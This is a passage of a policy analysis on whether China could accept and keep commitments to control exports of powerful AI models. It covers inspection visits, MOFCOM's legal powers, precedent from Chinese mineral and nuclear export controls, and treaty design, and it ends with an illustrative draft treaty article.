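During agreed visits, inspectors would compare a developer's licences with its sales records and its logs of who had copied the weights, and would count the chips in data centres. They couldn't prove that no hidden copy existed, but a company would have to falsify several sets of records to deceive them.

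Visits could cover a much larger share of AI licences than of ordinary trade, because few models would need licences. Suppose MOFCOM issued 200 licences in a year and exporters had broken the conditions of five. If inspectors checked 20 licences at random, they would have a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. Checking 60 would raise the chance to 84%. They would also have to recognise the violation.

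The American experience suggests several terms for these visits:

- The parties publish the procedures.
- MOFCOM answers each request within a fixed time, such as 20 days.
- A visit lasts at least two working days, and the price of the export doesn't matter.
- A shared register shows whether each visit took place and what the governments did afterwards.

To protect trade secrets, Chinese officials could lead each visit while foreign inspectors watched and chose which records to open. The inspectors would report only whether the records matched the licences. If inspections were reciprocal, the United States would also have to admit Chinese inspectors to American laboratories on the same terms, which American companies and security agencies would probably resist for much the same reasons as their Chinese counterparts.

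MOFCOM could allow these visits without amending Article 38 by publishing a notice that named the agreement and gave consent in advance. Companies that followed the procedure would then not risk a fine under Article 43. But the notice would cover only visits about exports. Checking a training run in Hangzhou that used Chinese chips would need a separate power, and the domestic law that the compute clause requires would have to expressly allow foreign inspectors to take part.

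## Whether Beijing would accept such commitments and keep them

MOFCOM could publish a notice that lets foreign inspectors into Chinese AI companies and withdraw it a month later. Chinese law allows officials to carry out most of the transfer clause, but it doesn't require them to do so or stop them from reversing what they have done. A treaty partner therefore has to judge why Beijing wants export controls. There is evidence both that China is building an ordinary non-proliferation system and that it is building a bargaining tool.

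### The non-proliferation reading

China has taken part in international nuclear export control groups since 1997, when it joined the Zangger Committee, which lists the nuclear exports for which a buyer must accept international safeguards. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear goods and technology and change the group's guidelines by consensus. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but China has written the group's lists into its own rules, so it already shares one set of controls with the United States, Japan and most of Europe. An annex of AI tests that changes only if no party objects would work in much the same way.

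In December 2021, a year after the Export Control Law took effect, the State Council published a white paper that presented export controls as a way to protect national security and meet international obligations. It promised cooperation with other governments and condemned the abuse of controls against other countries. The Dual-Use Regulation later merged four sets of weapons-related rules into one system, with end-user certificates and general licences that would be familiar to a German or American exporter.

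MOFCOM used similar language about AI in October 2026, in answers that ITHome carried in full. It said it wanted to prevent loss of control and improper spread of technology, and offered to work with other countries on both risks. The Chinese word for "spread", 扩散, also appears in the Export Control Law's phrase about non-proliferation obligations. The choice of word proves little, because 扩散 is an everyday word that also appears in the Chinese translation of the American "AI diffusion" rule. But it would let officials describe AI controls as non-proliferation without changing the statute.

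The ministry also called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, region or entity. The draft's wording supports the second claim, since none of the AI entries names a destination. The ban on malicious-code technology would apply equally to exports to Russia and to the United States.

China's conduct inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is less reassuring. After joining in 2004, it agreed to build more power reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The group's guidelines normally rule out reactor sales to such countries. China argued that an agreement made before it joined covered the reactors, and the United States disagreed. The group has no court to settle such disputes, and China went ahead. An AI agreement could avoid the same argument by listing every exempt existing contract in an annex.

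### The talks with Washington on AI incidents

The best recent evidence for the non-proliferation reading is that China is talking to the United States about AI risks at all. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a government dialogue on AI. The United States had not issued a similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

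In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China did not publicly endorse the proposal at the time, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The presidents met in Washington days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's term for AI), a further exchange by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents.

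In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be a modest first step towards shared tests. He described the incident channel as something the governments were still establishing, so the September announcement had not yet produced a working hotline.

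Most recently, at the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

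None of this is firm yet. The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some of the doubt concerns Washington, because Trump said at the same summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing sees an internal fight in the US government and doesn't know whom to talk to.

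An incident channel would also require little of either government, since each would have to warn the other after an incident but neither would have to restrict exports. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment weren't part of the AI discussions, so the talks leave out most of what the compute clause covers.

### The bargaining reading

Article 48 of the Export Control Law allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country or region that abuses export controls and thereby endangers China's national security and interests. The article doesn't define abuse or limit the response to the same kind of goods.

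The timing of recent controls fits that article better than it fits a concern about dangerous materials. MOFCOM banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after Washington blacklisted Chinese companies. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, within days of Trump's worldwide tariffs. In September 2025, Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October Beijing responded with sweeping rare-earth rules, according to CNA. Both governments shelved these measures after their presidents met in Busan, South Korea.

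MOFCOM gave no reason for the suspension, which came a little over a week after the tariff truce, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The ministry had justified the controls by saying that foreigners were passing Chinese rare earths on for military use. That danger can't have disappeared in four weeks. Either the ministry had exaggerated the danger or it was willing to tolerate it in return for lower tariffs, and both possibilities should worry a treaty partner.

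MOFCOM treated American companies similarly. It put dozens of them on the restricted-party list in the spring of 2025, as tariffs rose, then suspended its measures against 28 of them for 90 days in May, after an earlier truce. Any threat these companies posed to China's security was unlikely to have disappeared between April and the middle of May, so the suspension probably reflected the truce.

In January 2026, MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users, citing remarks by Japan's prime minister about Taiwan. It then listed 40 Japanese entities in February and June. These measures were unrelated to tariffs. MOFCOM can defend them as ordinary security policy, since many governments refuse to supply a rival's armed forces. But the ban began with a political quarrel, and Beijing could presumably lift it as part of a settlement.

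Some analysts read the AI draft the same way. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told KSL that it could be seen as a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI, robotics and telecommunications.

### What happened when the suspensions ran out

Two sets of suspensions reached their end dates in November 2026. MOFCOM let neither lapse and made neither permanent.

| Control | Imposed | Suspended in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
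|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter reviews of graphite | December 2024 | Until 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, for all destinations | April 2025 | No | In force |
| Wider controls on rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds | October 2025 | Until 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
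| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | No | In force |

The dates strongly support the bargaining reading. Under the American fact sheet on the truce, reproduced in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, Washington suspended its higher tariffs until 10 November 2026, the day China's suspension of the October controls was due to end. On 9 November China extended that suspension and its suspension of a 24 per cent tariff on American goods. Washington extended 178 tariff exclusions and its pause on measures against Chinese shipping, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The original suspensions ran for a year, but the extensions run for only two months, so both governments return to negotiations in January.

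The last column of the table also gives some support to the non-proliferation reading. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told VOA that MOFCOM had extended a pause in restrictions specific to the United States and had not dismantled its export-control regime. Beijing has been willing to trade away measures aimed at one country and a sudden expansion of its controls, but it has kept the basic licence requirement for every destination.

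China can bargain over a licence requirement without lifting it, because officials decide how quickly and generously to grant licences. In November 2025 the White House said that Beijing had agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, which would in effect have removed the April controls. Bloomberg reported that China had not confirmed this. A year later the two sides were still arguing about it. Bessent urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and a former senior US official told The National that some in the US government believed China had overpromised and underdelivered.

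### What this record implies for a promise about AI

China's truce promises were to allow more mineral exports, whereas the transfer clause would have it keep AI models in the country. Beijing has tended to tighten its export controls during disputes and relax them during truces. If it did the same with AI, a new dispute with Washington would lead to stricter licensing of model weights, which wouldn't break the transfer clause.

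The commitment might be at more risk when relations improved. A government that wanted access to Chinese models could ask for easier licences as part of a trade deal, much as Washington obtained the TikTok algorithm under licence. Beijing could also retaliate by no longer applying the clause, for example by approving open releases of powerful models after a new American chip rule. That would be a change from its past behaviour, but MOFCOM could easily announce it.

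China's controls on fentanyl precursors are a closer precedent than its controls on minerals, because China restricted the precursor exports at another government's request. It extended those controls even after the American side of the bargain had changed, though China has its own reasons to fight the drug trade.

Both readings are probably right about different items. Beijing has kept controls fairly steadily where it shares the danger, as with nuclear technology, and has bargained with them where it dominates the supply. AI includes both kinds of item. MOFCOM fears AI that attacks critical infrastructure, so it would have its own reason to keep controlling it. The draft's entry on the core technology of large models mainly protects valuable know-how, so Beijing would probably be more willing to bargain with it. A commitment that covered only abilities Chinese officials fear would be narrower,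 but more likely to last if relations worsened.

### China's objection to closed supplier groups

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime or the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It applied to join the missile regime in 2004, but the regime's members decide by consensus and did not admit China, in part because the United States doubted China's control of its missile exports.

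Chinese diplomats oppose such groups on principle as well as out of grievance. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons promise their members access to technology for peaceful uses. The diplomats object that a few rich states then meet separately, agree on what to withhold, and apply the result to countries that had no say. In December 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on peaceful uses by 78 votes to 55, with 32 abstentions. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

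The objection has some force. The Wassenaar lists can limit what a university in Nairobi buys, but Kenya has no vote on them. CNA reports that the American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of what Chinese customers might do there. Supplier groups can also protect their members' industries in the name of security.

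The members reply that a control works only if the states that make a technology agree to withhold it, and that a body open to every buyer would never agree on a list of what to control. China has accepted this reasoning in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the one large group that has admitted it. It opposed India's membership there because India hasn't signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't always object to restricted membership.

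The objection would also apply to an agreement between Beijing and Washington to withhold powerful models, since that would be a supplier group with two members, and most other countries would see it that way. China's Foreign Ministry said in September that it was willing to continue the dialogue with the United States but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing could defend a two-country agreement more easily if other states could join on equal terms and the text guaranteed them access to every model below the listed scores.

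### Easier exports for the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started to build an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as an independent intergovernmental body. The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Sudan and Tanzania.

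A day after the founding ceremony, Xi announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries. He also spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI and against putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. (MOFCOM's own controls rely on "national security and interests", which is hardly a narrow ground.)

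MOFCOM's October promise of easier technology exports among the organization's members follows from this position. It covers exports needed to build capacity, share technology and write rules together. Members of a supplier group agree on whom to refuse, whereas this organization's members are mostly buyers, and membership gives them easier access.

That still favours one group, and it could conflict with the transfer clause. Suppose the Hangzhou developer wanted to give a government laboratory in Iran or Sudan the weights of a model above the listed scores. The October promise would give MOFCOM a reason to make the export easy, while the transfer clause would require a licence with a binding ban on passing the weights on. Washington would probably expect MOFCOM to refuse. MOFCOM hasn't explained what the extra support would be, or whether it would cover technology on the prohibited list.

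The conflict would become more serious if the organization's members later adopted binding rules on sharing AI technology, because China would then have two sets of treaty duties. Negotiators should state in advance that the transfer clause prevails for covered models. Beijing could accept this without abandoning its promise, because most of what a developing country needs for training and public services would fall below the scores at which the clause applies.

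### The price Beijing would probably ask

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Its reaction to American controls on computing power suggests what kinds of measures it means. On 1 December MOFCOM called the new American rules on remote access to overseas computing power and on advanced semiconductors an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026).

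The compute clause is easier to accept than those rules because it applies the same limit to both countries and each government licenses its own companies. At 10^26 FLOP, it would also affect American developers first. Beijing would be much more reluctant to accept a lower cap like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. American companies already have their most powerful models, and a ban on large training runs would make it difficult for Chinese companies to match them. Beijing would at least want to know what would happen to existing models.

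In return for either clause, China would almost certainly ask the United States to relax its chip controls. The United States is unlikely to agree. Greer has kept those controls out of the AI talks, and American politics is moving toward tighter controls. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A smaller exchange might be possible, in which each side promises not to use the other's licence reports for sanctions.

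### American controls have been just as easy to reverse

Chinese officials could fairly ask the same questions about Washington. The Commerce Department dropped its rule on AI chips and model weights, shelved its rule on subsidiaries and lifted its limits on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, all within months of imposing them. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, describes the easing of US controls on Nvidia's H200 chip and China's suspension of its mineral controls as parts of the same de-escalation.

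Trump has openly linked chip limits to diplomacy with China. CNA, citing American media, reported that he put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen summit. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." In the same week he suggested that the United States might sell China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, and also said he would be content to sell China no chips at all.

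Congress could make American controls steadier by writing them into statutes, which a president can't repeal alone. A president could still delay enforcing them, as Trump did five times with the TikTok law. But Congress and the press can expose an American control that officials have stopped enforcing, whereas in China a treaty partner would depend more on MOFCOM's own reports.

Neither China nor the United States has a record of keeping export controls out of negotiations, so any protection against reversal should bind both governments. Beijing is unlikely to accept a promise that is harder for China to leave than for the United States.

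### Four ways to make a commitment last

A treaty in place of a political statement would have legal advantages for MOFCOM and would also settle what the parties had promised. The disputes over the Busan commitments and the unwritten understanding on military AI show why one agreed text matters. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and abrogate treaties, so a ministry couldn't end one by issuing a notice.

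In a treaty, Beijing would give up the freedom to reinterpret its promise, and other governments could cite a specific article when accusing it of a breach. A treaty would be harder on the American side, because it needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate and presidents have left arms-control treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did in 2002 and Trump did in 2019. If the Senate would not approve a treaty, a signed text in Chinese and English with a long notice period for withdrawal would be a reasonable second choice.

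A temporary control ends unless officials renew it, so each renewal is a chance to bargain, as the November extensions were. Replacing it with a permanent entry on the dual-use list would keep the control in force without renewal. Beijing would lose some flexibility, and Chinese developers could no longer hope that the rule would expire. MOFCOM could still release outdated models from control by updating the test scores.

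MOFCOM suspended the October 2025 controls 29 days after announcing them, even though they had no end date. The agreement would therefore have to forbid suspension as well as expiry.

Article 48 lets Beijing answer foreign controls with almost any measure. An agreement could list the permitted responses to a breach and rule out all others for covered models. The usual principle, that each side may suspend the duty the other has broken, works badly here. If an American company published a dangerous model and China replied by letting one of its own companies do the same, both models would be available to everyone, including criminals. The injured side should be free to withhold licence reports, inspections or technical help, but should have to keep its export controls in place.

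Beijing would thus lose one means of retaliation, though not a very useful one. Its leverage over the United States comes from minerals, which the agreement wouldn't cover.

A collapse in trade talks between China and the United States could also end their dialogue on AI. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials therefore discuss AI incidents, soybeans and tariffs. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that time is running out to preserve the détente. He expects Beijing to fall back on restricting rare-earth exports once the new Congress convenes in January.

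Of the four choices, separation would require Beijing to give up the most, because it could no longer demand looser American chip controls in return for cooperating on AI. Separation would also remove the kind of incentive that worked for fentanyl precursors. It may be better for the two governments to negotiate the AI commitment once, as part of a larger deal, exchange whatever concessions they agreed on, and then have officials who don't handle tariffs administer it.

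An invented article could combine the four choices.

> (1) This Agreement has no expiry date. A Party may withdraw only on 12 months' notice, and licence conditions it has already imposed remain in force. (2) Each Party shall control covered models under a permanent listing and shall not suspend that listing while it is a Party. (3) If a Party breaks this Agreement, the others may withhold reports, visits and technical assistance from it, but may not relax their own controls in response. (4) No Party may suspend its duties because of tariffs, sanctions or export controls on other items.

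MOFCOM could carry out most of this article with little effort. It would have to publish a permanent entry on the dual-use list and stop treating that entry as something it can suspend.

Beijing would resist paragraph 4 most, because China would have to keep restricting its own developers while Washington tightened its controls on the chips they need. Negotiators could offer a limited exception. If one party introduced a new control on AI chips, the other could call a meeting within 30 days and, if the meeting failed, give notice of withdrawal. The 12-month notice period would still apply, which is longer than the intervals between the last several summits.
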